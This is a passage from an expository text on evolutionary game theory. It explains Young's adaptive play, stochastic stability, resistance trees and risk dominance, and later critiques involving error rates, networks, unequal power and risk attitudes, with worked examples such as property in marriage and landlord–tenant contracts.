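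The argument that the population must reach one of the two starts from any record. It is possible, though unlikely, that every buyer and seller in the next twelve periods hears about the same twelve plays, the latest on record when those periods began. Within each side, everyone then makes the same choice. If the two sides' choices match, later players may happen to sample only these twelve new plays, and they will then repeat the same choices until those fill the record.

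The choices in the new run may not match. For example, the buyers may have been friendly and the sellers aggressive. If the next twelve buyers all sample this run, they see only aggressive sellers and turn aggressive too. If the sellers meanwhile keep sampling the old plays, they stay aggressive. The result is twelve plays of mutual aggression, which can then spread through the record in the same way.

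Each of these coincidences is improbable but possible, so there is some number of periods *M* and some probability *p* above zero such that, from any starting record, the population reaches a convention within *M* periods with probability at least *p*. The chance that it is still unsettled after *rM* periods is therefore at most (1 − *p*)^*r*, which shrinks to zero as *r* grows.

The sample *s* has to be small relative to the record *m* because the sellers in this argument must still be able to sample the old plays 24 periods later. Young's 1993 theorem requires *s* ≤ *m*/(*L* + 2). Each combination of actions has a minimum number of best replies, made by one player at a time, that lead from it to a strict equilibrium, and *L* is the largest of these minimums. In the friendly-or-aggressive game, a mismatch becomes a match as soon as one player switches, so *L* is 1 and players may sample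 up to a third of the record.

Later authors have usually assumed that players sample at most half of the record of recent plays. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, proved that this is stricter than necessary in coordination games with two players and two actions. Play in these games converges to a convention if the sample leaves out any part of the record, and the size of such a sample does not affect which conventions are most likely in the long run.

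But the sample has to leave something out. Bokrantz gives an example in which two players each choose whether to yield, as two drivers might at a one-lane bridge. If exactly one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets √2. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose that the players have always failed, either both yielding or both refusing, and that each knows the whole record. Then both have seen the same thing, so they respond in the same way and fail again, forever. (The √2 ensures that a player is never indifferent, since an indifferent player might choose at random and break the pattern.) If each hears only part of the record, one may hear mostly of drivers who yielded and the other mostly of drivers who refused, and then exactly one will yield.

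Occasional errors do not always stop players with too little memory from miscoordinating. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) analyzes a battle of the sexes in which the record holds only two plays. When errors are very rare, the couple spend a third of their time together at the ballet, a third together at the football, and a third in a cycle in which they miss each other every time.

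Young's theorem does not cover every game. In some games best replies can chase each other in a circle, and Young constructed one with a cycle of twelve steps from which adaptive play may never escape. He therefore restricted the theorem to what he called weakly acyclic games, in which some sequence of best replies leads from every starting point to a strict equilibrium. This is less restrictive than it looks. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, proved that in almost every large game that has an equilibrium without randomizing, best replies lead from every non-equilibrium combination of actions to every such equilibrium. (They assume that no player is ever exactly indifferent.)

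Without errors, adaptive play explains how a convention forms, but which one forms depends on the early plays and who happens to hear about them. A market with a friendly past will probably become friendly permanently. Myerson's two islands could have come to differ in this way.

### What rare errors change

When ε is positive, a convention is no longer permanent, because a long enough run of errors can turn any record into any other. A finite Markov chain with this property has exactly one long-run distribution, meaning that if it runs for long enough, it spends a fixed share of its time in each state, wherever it started. Both of Myerson's islands would therefore eventually average the same share of time in each state.

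A state *x* is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time that the population spends in it, μ^ε(*x*), stays above zero as the error rate ε goes to zero. Foster and Young introduced this idea in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990) because evolutionary stability does not account for continual random shocks. Friendliness and aggression are both evolutionarily stable, but only one is stochastically stable.

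To find out which, suppose that the market is in the friendly convention and a few sellers are aggressive by mistake. We know from the invasion barriers that aggression becomes as good as friendliness when a third of partners are aggressive, which is four in a sample of twelve. A buyer who hears about four such sellers may therefore choose aggression without making a mistake, and other buyers may hear about the same four sellers and do the same. Once at least four buyers have been aggressive, sellers who hear about them may turn aggressive too, and the market can reach the aggressive convention without another error. Four mistakes by buyers would work equally well, but two by each side would not, because no sample would then contain more than two aggressive partners.

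In the opposite direction, a buyer is willing to switch only if at least two-thirds of his sample is friendly, so it takes eight mistakes to dislodge the aggressive convention.

When ε is small, the difference between four errors and eight is enormous. The chance in any period that the market starts to shift from friendliness to aggression is roughly *c*₁ε⁴, and the chance of the reverse shift is roughly *c*₂ε⁸, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ do not depend on ε. In the long run there must be as many shifts one way as the other, so

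(share of time friendly) × *c*₁ε⁴ ≈ (share of time aggressive) × *c*₂ε⁸.

The ratio of time spent in the friendly convention to time spent in the aggressive one is therefore about (*c*₂/*c*₁)ε⁴. With an error rate of 1%, ε⁴ is one in a hundred million, and it goes to zero as ε does. Mutual aggression is the only stochastically stable convention, even though everyone earns 20 instead of 50. A market that starts out friendly may still stay friendly for a very long time, because four errors seldom happen close together and become known to the same people.

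The order in which one takes the limits matters, because past play determines which convention takes hold if errors are impossible, but its influence eventually disappears if errors can occur, even very rarely.

### Resistances and trees

Young defines the resistance of a transition between two conventions as the smallest number of errors needed to make it. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, defines the cost of a transition in a way that also covers other kinds of random choice. If *P*^ε is the probability of a transition, its cost is the limit of log *P*^ε / log ε as ε goes to zero. A transition that needs four errors has a probability of about ε⁴ and a cost of 4, and one that can never happen has an infinite cost.

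Comparing the two resistances is enough when there are only two conventions. With three or more, a convention may be easy to leave in one direction and hard to leave in another, and the easiest route from one convention to another may pass through a third. Young handled these cases by adapting a method that Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell had developed for physical systems with small random disturbances.

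Each convention is a point in a graph, with an arrow from each point to every other, and each arrow is marked with its resistance. A tree rooted at convention *i* is a set of arrows in which every other convention has exactly one arrow leaving it, and following the arrows from any point leads to *i*. The resistance of a tree is the sum of the resistances of its arrows. The stochastic potential of *i* is the lowest resistance of any tree rooted at *i*, and the stochastically stable conventions are those with the lowest stochastic potential.

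Young uses trees because of an older theorem about Markov chains. The long-run probability of a state is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at it. Each tree's term in the sum is the product of the probabilities of its arrows. If three arrows have probabilities of about ε², ε³ and ε⁴, their product is about ε⁹, so multiplying the probabilities adds the resistances. When ε is tiny, the term with the smallest exponent is larger than all the others combined.

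In the friendly-or-aggressive game, each tree is a single arrow. The tree rooted at aggression is the arrow from friendliness to aggression, with resistance 4. The tree rooted at friendliness is the reverse arrow, with resistance 8, so aggression has the lower stochastic potential.

### The link to risk dominance

Mutual aggression is also the risk-dominant equilibrium of this game, which is not a coincidence. Suppose a two-by-two game has two strict equilibria, X and Y. For *i* = 1, 2, let α*ᵢ* be player *i*'s loss from departing alone from X, and β*ᵢ* the loss from departing alone from Y. In the X convention, player *i* is willing to switch once the other side plays its part in Y in a share α*ᵢ*/(α*ᵢ* + β*ᵢ*) of the sample. For the friendliness convention, this share is 10/(10 + 20), or one third.

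Only one side needs to be persuaded at first, so the resistance of leaving X is the smaller of the two players' shares, multiplied by *s*. The resistance of leaving Y is *s* times the smaller of β₁/(α₁ + β₁) and β₂/(α₂ + β₂). A little algebra shows that X is at least as hard to leave as Y exactly when

α₁α₂ ≥ β₁β₂.

This is Harsanyi and Selten's test for risk dominance. (When *s* is small, rounding the errors up to whole numbers can produce ties.)

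Harsanyi and Selten asked what a player should do when unsure of the other player. In Young's model, each buyer or seller acts on a definite estimate of how often people on the other side are friendly, without reasoning about safety. The risk-dominant equilibrium lasts because it takes more errors to upset it.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993), published in the same issue of *Econometrica* as Young's paper, reached the same result for symmetric games with a different model. In a single finite population, the strategy that is currently doing better gains followers, while occasional mutations disturb the process. Players don't sample from a record of past play, as they do in Young's model. In a population of 90 playing the friendly-or-aggressive game, it would take about 30 mutants to overturn friendliness and about 60 to overturn aggression.

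The result also holds when people learn in other ways. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) considers players who form no beliefs about others and simply repeat actions that have worked well for them. In two-by-two coordination games, only risk-dominant equilibria can be stochastically stable for these players too. Newton shows that people need not all learn in the same way. Roughly, Newton's condition has two parts. A person must be at least as likely to turn aggressive when a given group of acquaintances is aggressive and the rest are friendly as to turn friendly when that group is friendly and the rest are aggressive. Additional aggressors must also never make the person less likely to turn aggressive. If everyone's learning rule meets this condition, universal aggression is stochastically stable, even if some people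 choose best replies and others imitate whoever is doing well.

Whether the long-run convention is good depends on what players get when they fail to match. In a pure coordination game, where players who mismatch get nothing, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' payoffs. If the game is also symmetric, that equilibrium is better for everybody. Friendliness does not become the long-run convention in Myerson's game because an aggressor gets 40 when matched with a friendly player, who gets nothing.

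Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, illustrates the point with two commodities that could serve as money. Each is worth *a* as a means of exchange if the other person uses it too, and *b* as jewellery whatever the other person does. People would be best off with the commodity that has the higher *a* + *b*, but the process selects the one with the higher *a* + 2*b*. Suppose the first commodity has *a* = 10 and *b* = 1, and the second has *a* = 4 and *b* = 5. When everyone uses the same commodity, the first is worth 11 to each user and the second only 9. The process still selects the second, because its *a* + 2*b* is 14 and the first's is 12. The second is safer to hold, since it is worth 5 if the other person won't accept it, while the first is worth only 1.

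#### What the result depends on

In Young's model, nobody counts the same play twice in a sample. Sjaak Hurkens studied a nearly identical process in which players can do so. Bokrantz explains that a buyer may then hear about the same aggressive seller four times and take it for four cases, so a single error can overturn either convention. Both conventions therefore remain possible as errors become rare, and the link to risk dominance disappears. Hurkens's process still always ends up in a minimal curb set, which is a curb set with no smaller one inside it. Each strict equilibrium is a minimal curb set on its own.

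A person might never recognise a rumour as one they had already heard, so Young's assumption isn't obviously the more realistic one.

The number of players in each game also matters. In two-by-two games, the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction is stochastically stable, but Maruta and Okada (2007), in *Multiplicity and Sensitivity of Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, show that this rule is unreliable in games with more players. In one of their examples, four people each choose A or B. If all four choose B, each gets β. If all four choose A, each gets α, which may be little more than half of β. Choosing B gives nothing unless everybody does it, but choosing A gives some tiny amount if two or three people do. However small that amount is, everyone choosing A is the only stochastically stable outcome. If everyone is choosing B and one person switches to A by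 mistake, the others get nothing from B and can do slightly better by switching too. When one person leaves A by mistake, the other three still do slightly better by staying.

### Who owns the property in a marriage

We need the tree method once there are three conventions. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, works through an example about property in marriage. In eighteenth-century Britain, people expected a wife to give up control of her property to her husband, while other societies have had other rules. Suppose each partner proposes one of three arrangements, and the marriage goes ahead only if they propose the same one. The woman's payoff comes first.

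| | Man proposes that she own everything | Man proposes joint ownership | Man proposes that he own everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Woman proposes that she own everything** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Woman proposes joint ownership** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Woman proposes that he own everything** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

All three arrangements are strict equilibria, and none is better than another for both partners.

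Start from the convention that women own everything, under which men get 1. Suppose that a share *q* of women mistakenly propose that the man own everything. A man who proposes the same expects 5*q*, and one who sticks to the convention expects 1 − *q*. He is willing to switch when *q* reaches 1/6. If the mistaken women propose joint ownership instead, he compares 3*q* with 1 − *q*, and *q* must reach 1/4. A woman has much more to lose by switching, so it would take a far larger share of mistaken men to persuade her. The resistance is the smaller figure in each case, here as a share of the sample:

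| Resistance of moving from | to women owning | to joint ownership | to men owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| women owning | – | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| joint ownership | 3/8 | – | 3/8 |
| men owning | 1/6 | 1/4 | – |

Three conventions give nine trees. In the next table W stands for women owning, J for joint ownership and M for men owning.

| Root | Arrows in the tree | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| J | W→J, M→J | 1/4 + 1/4 = 12/24 |
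| J | W→M, M→J | 1/6 + 1/4 = 10/24 |
| J | M→W, W→J | 1/6 + 1/4 = 10/24 |
| M | W→M, J→M | 1/6 + 3/8 = 13/24 |
| M | J→W, W→M | 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24 |
| M | W→J, J→M | 1/4 + 3/8 = 15/24 |
| W | M→W, J→W | 1/6 + 3/8 = 13/24 |
| W | J→M, M→W | 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24 |
| W | M→J, J→W | 1/4 + 3/8 = 15/24 |

Joint ownership has the lowest stochastic potential, 1/6 + 1/4, so it is the stochastically stable convention. In both of its trees with the least total resistance, play moves from one unequal convention to the other, and then to joint ownership.

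The process can select joint ownership even when it gives the couple less in total than the alternatives. Suppose joint ownership gives each partner *x* instead of 3, perhaps because managing property together is a nuisance. Its least-resistance tree then has a total resistance of 1/6 + 1/(1 + *x*), compared with 1/6 + *x*/(*x* + 5) for either alternative. Joint ownership has the lower resistance whenever *x* is above √5, or about 2.24. At *x* = 2.25, the process would still select joint ownership, although the couple would get a total of only 4.5 from it and 6 from either alternative.

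Young admits that so simple a model should not be taken literally, but he thinks the reason for the result is robust. A convention that leaves one side with very little is easy to dislodge, because that side will try something else after only a few encouraging experiences. He proves that in any pure coordination game the stable convention is efficient, meaning no other would be better for everybody, and that it comes close to doing as well as possible for the least satisfied group. He measures a group's satisfaction by what it gets as a share of the most it could get under any convention. Joint ownership gives both sexes 3/5 of their maximum, while each of the other two conventions leaves one sex with 1/5.

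In the calculation, men overthrow the convention that women own everything only after some women mistakenly offer them a better deal, which the men accept. A man who demanded more while women were still following the convention would stay unmarried. Young's conclusion that social change is "driven by those who have the most to gain from change" therefore describes only half of what happens. If the mistakes came mostly from the people who stood to gain by them, the resistances would be different.

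In this example joint ownership also risk-dominates either alternative, since 3 × 3 is more than 5 × 1. With more than two conventions, however, risk dominance and stochastic stability can select different ones. Young mentions a game in which an outcome with payoffs (6, 6) is stochastically stable although one with payoffs (4, 10) is risk-dominant. Adding a third convention with payoffs (14, 1) is enough to produce this result. With only the first two, the process would select (4, 10). With the third, people can move from (4, 10) to (14, 1) at a resistance of 2/9 and then to (6, 6) at 1/7, a total of about 0.37. The lowest total resistance for a tree rooted at (4, 10) is about 0.39.

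### Precedent in place of insight

In the driving game, with a sample of twelve, leaving either convention takes six errors, so both are stochastically stable. The model implies that nearly everyone will keep to the same side at nearly any time, but chance will determine which side. If a few more drivers than usual happen to keep left, some drivers who hear about them will keep left too, and their choices go into the record for others to hear about.

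Schelling also counted precedent among the things that can make an option stand out, but in his account a precedent works because each player can see that the other will notice it too. Young's drivers do not have to think about what anyone else notices, which removes the regress that troubled Ann and Bob. If Ann hears that nine of the last twelve people in Bob's position called heads, she has a reason to call heads that does not depend on what Bob thinks she will do. She resembles the level-1 player in a level-*k* model, except that she relies on evidence about how people behave instead of imagining an unreflective opponent.

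Wallace and Young (2015) write in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that an equilibrium in traditional game theory is a kind of consistency between beliefs and strategies, while in evolutionary game theory it is a resting point for a whole population. Nobody in the population has to know that it is an equilibrium, or even know the other side's payoffs.

Young's model does not explain how people coordinate without a history. Two strangers trying to meet in New York for the first time have no earlier meetings to sample, yet Schelling's respondents managed quite well without any. Young also assumes that players know from the start which past events are relevant. A driver who has heard about carts on a farm track and lorries on a main road must decide whether they are precedents for the same situation. People will learn the same thing from the past only if they sort it in similar ways,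 and they seem to need shared salience to do that.

Schelling's and Young's accounts also differ on the friendly-or-aggressive game. In Schelling's, a cue that makes each person more than two-thirds sure that the other will be friendly is enough for both to be friendly, and nothing implies that this will later break down. In Young's, friendliness can begin in the same way and last for generations, but if people keep making random errors, the population will be aggressive most of the time in the very long run.

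Myerson thought that only a leader could move the islanders to the better equilibrium. Young's players cannot lead, because they never consider how their choices will affect later ones. In his 2015 review, Young defends this assumption for large populations, where one person can seldom change much within a reasonable time, but he accepts that a religious leader or village elder may be able to shift a small community by setting a public example. He adds that such people have a lot of standing to lose if the attempt fails, so they may be among the least willing to try.

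## How errors, networks and unequal power alter the long-run prediction

Young's model implies that a market playing the friendly-or-aggressive game will be aggressive most of the time in the very long run. This prediction matters little if the market will not last that long.

### How long a convention lasts

If overturning a convention takes *r* errors, the chance that it gives way in any one period is roughly proportional to ε^*r*, so the expected wait is roughly proportional to 1/ε^*r*. With an error rate of 5%, the wait is about 160,000 periods for four errors and 26 billion for eight, ignoring constants that depend on when the errors happen and who hears about them. With one meeting a day, friendliness would last about 440 years and aggression about 70 million. If people sampled 24 plays instead of 12, overturning either convention would take twice as many errors, so friendliness would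 also last about 70 million years.

People often change their minds together, because of a speech, a news story or a book. Young considers this case in his 1996 paper. If each new idea persuades *p* people at once, overturning a convention takes about *r*/*p* ideas. With *p* = 2, the waits fall to about 400 and 160,000 periods, but leaving aggression still takes twice as many ideas. Young concludes that shared influences do not change which convention is stable, provided each idea reaches only a small part of the population. An idea that persuaded eight people at once could overturn either convention by itself, and aggression would no longer be the more stable one in the model.

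### Neighbours and small samples

The waits are also shorter if people deal mainly with their neighbours. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines what people do over any realistic period when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, but that errors can determine it when people interact with a few neighbours.

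A ring of players, each playing the friendly-or-aggressive game with the person on either side, shows why. Someone with one friendly and one aggressive neighbour does better by being aggressive, because aggression is risk-dominant. So if two neighbours turn aggressive by mistake, both have a reason to stay aggressive, and the people on either side of them have a reason to join in. With an error rate of 5%, any given pair of neighbours errs together about once in 400 periods. In a ring of 400 people, this happens to some pair in most periods. Aggression then spreads from many places at once, so a larger ring takes no longer to convert. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, call this local reinforcement and note that it works in many networks made up of small, close-knit groups.

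Friendliness can't spread in this way. The person at the edge of a friendly group has one aggressive neighbour and soon turns aggressive. Universal aggression ends only if mistakes leave no two aggressive people side by side, which requires half the people in the ring to make mistakes. Local interaction therefore speeds up the move to the risk-dominant convention but not the move away from it.

Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi found that adding distant links to such a network slows the change, whereas diseases spread faster through well-connected populations. A single infected contact can pass on a disease, but a person with many contacts will not change conventions until enough of them have.

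A behavior can spread without local interaction if people rely on very small samples. William Sandholm studied large populations in which people never err but respond to only a few others. In the friendly-or-aggressive game, a person who hears about two people will be aggressive if either of them was. When 10% of the population is aggressive, 19% of samples of two include at least one aggressor, so aggression grows without any further mistakes.

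### Bergin and Lipman's objection

Young assumed that people are equally likely to err under any convention. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that the long-run prediction depends heavily on this assumption. If errors represent experiments, people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, whereas people in a bad convention might do so in the hope of something better.

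Suppose people in the market err with probability ε when aggression is the convention, but only with probability ε^*a* when friendliness is. Four errors in the friendly convention then have a probability of about ε^(4*a*), compared with ε⁸ for eight errors in the aggressive one. If *a* exceeds 2, friendliness is stochastically stable. With ε = 5% and *a* = 2.5, people in the friendly convention would err about once in 1,800 choices, and the market would be friendly for about 400 times as long as it was aggressive.

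Bergin and Lipman's theorem is much more general. It applies to any process that settles into one of several conventions when nobody errs. For any division of time among those conventions, some set of error rates, all as small as one likes, brings the long-run division as close to it as one likes. This is possible because a convention lasts longer when people err less often under it, so adjusting the error rates can favour any convention. Predicting the long-run outcome therefore requires an explanation of why people make errors and how often, not just the assumption that errors are rare.

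The theorem relies on some error rates shrinking much faster than others. If friendly people always erred one-hundredth as often as aggressive people, the resistances would still be four and eight, and aggression would still be the stable convention in the limit. But the limit can be a poor guide when errors are more common. With an error rate of 5% under aggression, the market would be friendly for roughly 600 times as long as it was aggressive. Aggression would predominate only if that rate fell below 1%.

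### Errors that depend on what they cost

One reply to Bergin and Lipman is to derive the error rates from the payoffs. The most common way to do so is the logit rule. If a player expects *U*_A from being aggressive and *U*_F from being friendly, the probability that he is aggressive is

e^(*U*_A/η) / (e^(*U*_A/η) + e^(*U*_F/η)),

where η is the amount of noise. When η is very large, he chooses almost at random. As η shrinks, he almost always chooses the better action, and the probability of a mistake that costs *d* falls roughly like e^(−*d*/η). Expensive mistakes are therefore much rarer than cheap ones.

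Under this rule, a convention's resistance is the sum of the losses people suffer in leaving it. In a large friendly population, the first aggressor loses 10. The loss shrinks steadily and reaches zero when a third of the population is aggressive, so the total is ½ × ⅓ × 10, or about 1.7 per member. In an aggressive population, the first friendly person loses 20, and the loss reaches zero only when two-thirds are friendly, so the total is ½ × ⅔ × 20, or about 6.7 per member. Aggression is now four times as hard to leave as friendliness, rather than twice as hard.

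Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, instead let players choose how careful to be. Avoiding mistakes takes effort, so players are most careful where they would lose the most by a mistake. This makes mistakes rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium and restores the original prediction. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) traces the result to the assumption that players consider what they would lose by a mistake, rather than the effort of being careful.

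The two sides disagree about this assumption. A friendly person who errs loses 10 and an aggressive person loses 20, so people who think about losses err more often in the friendly convention. But friendly people earn 50 and aggressive people only 20, so people who experiment because they are dissatisfied do so more often in the aggressive convention. Slips seem to follow the first pattern and deliberate experiments the second, and a real population will have some of each.

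The logit rule can also make waits much shorter, even when everyone meets everyone else. Suppose that in a large population, 5% of people who reconsider choose aggression by mistake when everyone else is friendly. Once 10% of the population is aggressive, the expected payoff from aggression is only 7 lower than from friendliness, instead of 10 lower, so about 11% of people who reconsider choose aggression. The aggressive share keeps growing and reaches nine-tenths by the time each person has reconsidered about fifteen times. But if the initial error rate is below about 4.3%, the growth stalls when around a tenth of the population is aggressive, and a large population can stay mostly friendly almost indefinitely.

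Kreindler and Young proved that such a threshold exists in every two-by-two coordination game of this kind. Below it, the wait grows exponentially with the number of people, while above it the wait has a ceiling regardless of population size. With initial error rates of about 5%, the wait above the threshold is typically 20 to 50 periods. Long waits are therefore not inevitable in evolutionary models, but a small difference in how often people err can determine whether a change happens quickly or too slowly to matter in practice.

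### Young's theorem on efficiency and fairness

Young proved in his 1996 paper that the stable convention in a pure coordination game is efficient and leaves no class very dissatisfied. The theorem sets a minimum for the satisfaction of the least satisfied class, measured as its payoff as a share of the most it could get. It does not cover the friendly-or-aggressive game, which is not a pure coordination game.

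The floor depends on two numbers. The first, *w*⁺, is the highest satisfaction that any convention gives to its least satisfied class. The second, *w*⁻, measures how the worst-off class fares when another class gets everything it could want. (For each class, take the conventions that satisfy it fully and find the lowest satisfaction that any of them gives to anyone. *w*⁻ is the largest of these figures.) With two classes, the least satisfied class under a stable convention gets at least

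(*w*⁺ − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ = *w*⁻(1 − (*w*⁺)²) / ((1 + *w*⁻)(*w*⁺ + *w*⁻)).

In the earlier example about property in marriage, joint ownership gives *w*⁺ = 0.6 and ownership by one sex gives *w*⁻ = 0.2. The formula then gives ρ ≈ 0.13 and a floor of about 0.41. Only joint ownership is above the floor, so it must be the stable convention, and we don't need to compare the nine trees.

When there are so many possible contracts that one side can gain a little at a small loss to the other, ρ approaches zero. The stable contract then approaches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have got. This result depends on what happens when people fail to match. In another of Young's models, two sides who together ask for less than the whole each get what they asked for, and the stable division approaches the Nash bargaining solution instead.

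### When people err in their own class's interest

In Young's model, an unequal convention falls because members of the class that benefits from it mistakenly offer better terms to the other class. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, find this implausible because landlords seldom offer tenants a better contract by accident, while tenants sometimes refuse a bad one. They therefore assume that people who depart from a convention usually do so in ways that would benefit their own class if everyone followed.

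Suppose landlords and tenants can use an equal contract, which gives each side 3, or an unequal one, which gives the tenant 1 and the landlord 4. If they propose different contracts, both get nothing. The equal contract has the higher total payoff (6 rather than 5), and it is risk-dominant because the product of its payoffs is larger (3 × 3 rather than 1 × 4).

Under the unequal contract, a landlord is willing to switch when more than 4/7 of tenants insist on equality, and a tenant when more than 1/4 of landlords offer it. Under the equal contract, a landlord is willing to switch when more than 3/7 of tenants accept unequal terms, and a tenant when more than 3/4 of landlords insist on them. The table shows the smallest number of errors that can end each convention when there are 100 landlords. "Deliberate" means that people never err against their own class's interest.

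| Errors | Number of tenants | To end the unequal contract | To end the equal contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 25 landlords | 43 tenants |
| Random | 300 | 25 landlords | 75 landlords |
| Deliberate | 100 | 58 tenants | 75 landlords |
| Deliberate | 300 | 172 tenants | 75 landlords |

The unequal contract is the harder one to end only in the last row. Neither deliberate errors nor unequal numbers alone reverse Young's result, but together they make an unfair and wasteful contract stable.

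The tenants' larger numbers hurt them because they act independently. A group of 300 is much less likely than a group of 100 to have 57% of its members happen to defy a convention at the same time. This differs from the familiar argument that members of large groups leave the work to each other. In the model, the poor can also remain at a disadvantage without laws or political power keeping them there, whereas North gives both a large part in his explanation of why bad rules last.

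Hwang and colleagues also allow for errors that are only partly deliberate. An error that favors one's own class has probability ε, and an error against it has probability ε^*k*, so errors are random if *k* = 1. When tenants are numerous enough, the unequal contract is stable if *k* exceeds the ratio of what tenants get from the equal contract to what they get from the unequal one, which is 3 in this example. If ε is 5%, this condition requires landlords to offer the equal contract by mistake less than once in 8,000 choices.

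This is a demanding condition. In an experiment by Wooyoung Lim and Philip Neary, people departed from their best reply about 21% of the time when that reply was the option they liked less, but only 2% of the time when it was the option they preferred. Those rates imply that errors are directed, but the corresponding *k* of about 2.4 would not be enough here. A less unequal contract, under which tenants got 1.5 instead of 1, would need a *k* of only 2.

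The larger class's disadvantage also depends on how many people each side responds to. In the table, each landlord takes account of all the tenants. If everyone instead sampled twelve members of the other class, as in Young's model, the total number of tenants would not matter. It would take seven tenants to end the unequal contract and nine landlords to end the equal one, so the equal contract would be stable again. Hwang and colleagues extend their result to networks in which most poor people deal with a few local landlords, while the rich deal with people in many places. The result therefore seems to describe a scattered peasantry facing a well-connected elite better than large groups facing small ones in general.

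### Attitudes to risk

The models so far assume that people care only about their average payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let them like or dislike risk. A person values an uncertain payoff *Z* at

(1/β) log E[e^(β*Z*)],

where E stands for the average. For small β, this is approximately the average payoff plus β/2 times the variance, so a person with a positive β likes risk and one with a negative β dislikes it.

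In the friendly-or-aggressive game, friendliness is the riskier choice, because it earns either 50 or nothing while aggression earns either 40 or 20. If everyone is fond enough of risk, friendliness becomes the stable convention. If people dislike risk, aggression becomes even more secure. With equally likely errors, friendliness takes over at a β of about 0.02, which means that people would value an even chance of 50 or nothing at about 31, instead of its average of 25. Under the logit rule, they would have to value it at about 34.

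People in one population usually differ in their attitudes. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, show that a population can then remain split, with one group following each convention. Let *p* be the share of people in the group that is fonder of risk. Members of this group prefer friendliness once a share τ₁ of the whole population is friendly, and everyone else prefers it only above a higher share, τ₂. In a large population, the split is the only stochastically stable state if

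2τ₁ < *p* < 2τ₂ − 1.

The condition requires that entering the split take fewer errors than leaving it, on both sides. From universal aggression, it takes errors by a share τ₁ of the population to make the risk-lovers switch, and errors by *p* − τ₁ to make them switch back. From universal friendliness, it takes errors by 1 − τ₂ to reach the split, and errors by τ₂ − *p* to return.

Suppose that 30% of the islanders would value an even chance of 50 or nothing at 42, while the rest are neutral towards risk. The risk-lovers are willing to be friendly if a tenth of the population is, so τ₁ is 0.1, and τ₂ is 2/3 as before. Both inequalities hold. In the long run, the risk-lovers are friendly and earn 15 on average, while the others are aggressive and earn 26. The average islander gets 22.7, which is slightly more than if everyone were aggressive but much less than the 50 each would get if everyone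 were friendly. In an example from Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, a similar split is worse on average than either convention.

If the risk-lovers made up more than a third of the islanders, universal friendliness would be stable instead, because there would be enough of them to make winning over the rest easier than losing them. In this model, a large enough minority with an unusual taste for risk could do what Myerson expected of a leader.

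### Which predictions survive

The long-run prediction is most dependable in games where one convention is both better for everybody and safer. Suppose one action earns 4 if the other player matches it and 1 if not, while a second action earns 2 if matched and 0 if not. Everybody is better off if all choose the first action, and its worst payoff is also higher. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang prove that such a convention is stochastically stable whatever people's attitude to risk, under both equally likely errors and the logit rule. It can still fail to be stochastically stable if error rates vary as freely as Bergin and Lipman allow.

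When the better convention is the riskier one, most of the models predict the safer one in the long run, and the pattern of contacts makes little difference. According to Newton, Blume proved in 1993 that this holds on every network under the logit rule. Marcin Pęski showed in 2010 that the safer convention is also stable when all errors are equally likely, though other outcomes may be stable too on some networks.

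Newton's result about populations that mix learning rules also covers people who switch between rules, provided each rule favours the safer convention. Some reasonable rules do not favour it. For example, a person who cares equally about both players' payoffs counts a total of 100 when both are friendly and 40 otherwise, so he never has a reason to be aggressive. Newton's theorem does not show what happens in a population that includes many such people.

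The prediction also changes if people can choose whom they meet. In *Competition Among Conventions*, Oechssler (1993) imagined several towns, each starting with its own convention. People play only with others in their town, but occasionally they can move to another town and change their behaviour. Nobody makes mistakes. If Myerson's two islands had a ferry, aggressive islanders earning 20 would see that they could earn 50 by moving to the friendly island and being friendly there, and the aggressive island would empty. Oechssler proved that if the best symmetric equilibria are strict, the process can settle only on an efficient convention. The result requires that the better convention already exist somewhere and that people be free to leave the worse one.

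## Conventions observed in experiments and in history

The models disagree about which convention prevails in the very long run, but they largely agree about what societies should look like in the meantime. Young lists five patterns in his 2015 review:

- Persistence: norms outlast the conditions that gave rise to them. Until recently, hedge funds typically took 20% of profits, a rate that Alfred Winslow Jones introduced in the 1940s and justified by saying that Phoenician merchants had charged it.
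- Tipping: once enough people have switched, the rest follow quickly.
- Punctuated equilibrium: persistence and tipping together produce long periods of calm broken by sudden shifts.
- Compression: people in the same community act more alike than their circumstances warrant.
- Local conformity and global diversity: similar communities that have little contact may follow different norms.

All five can result from positive feedback alone, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more people take it. Stochastic stability is harder to demonstrate. If groups playing the friendly-or-aggressive game became uniformly friendly or uniformly aggressive, that would be evidence of positive feedback. Evidence for stochastic stability would require friendly groups to turn aggressive much more often than aggressive groups turn friendly.

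### Tipping and thresholds

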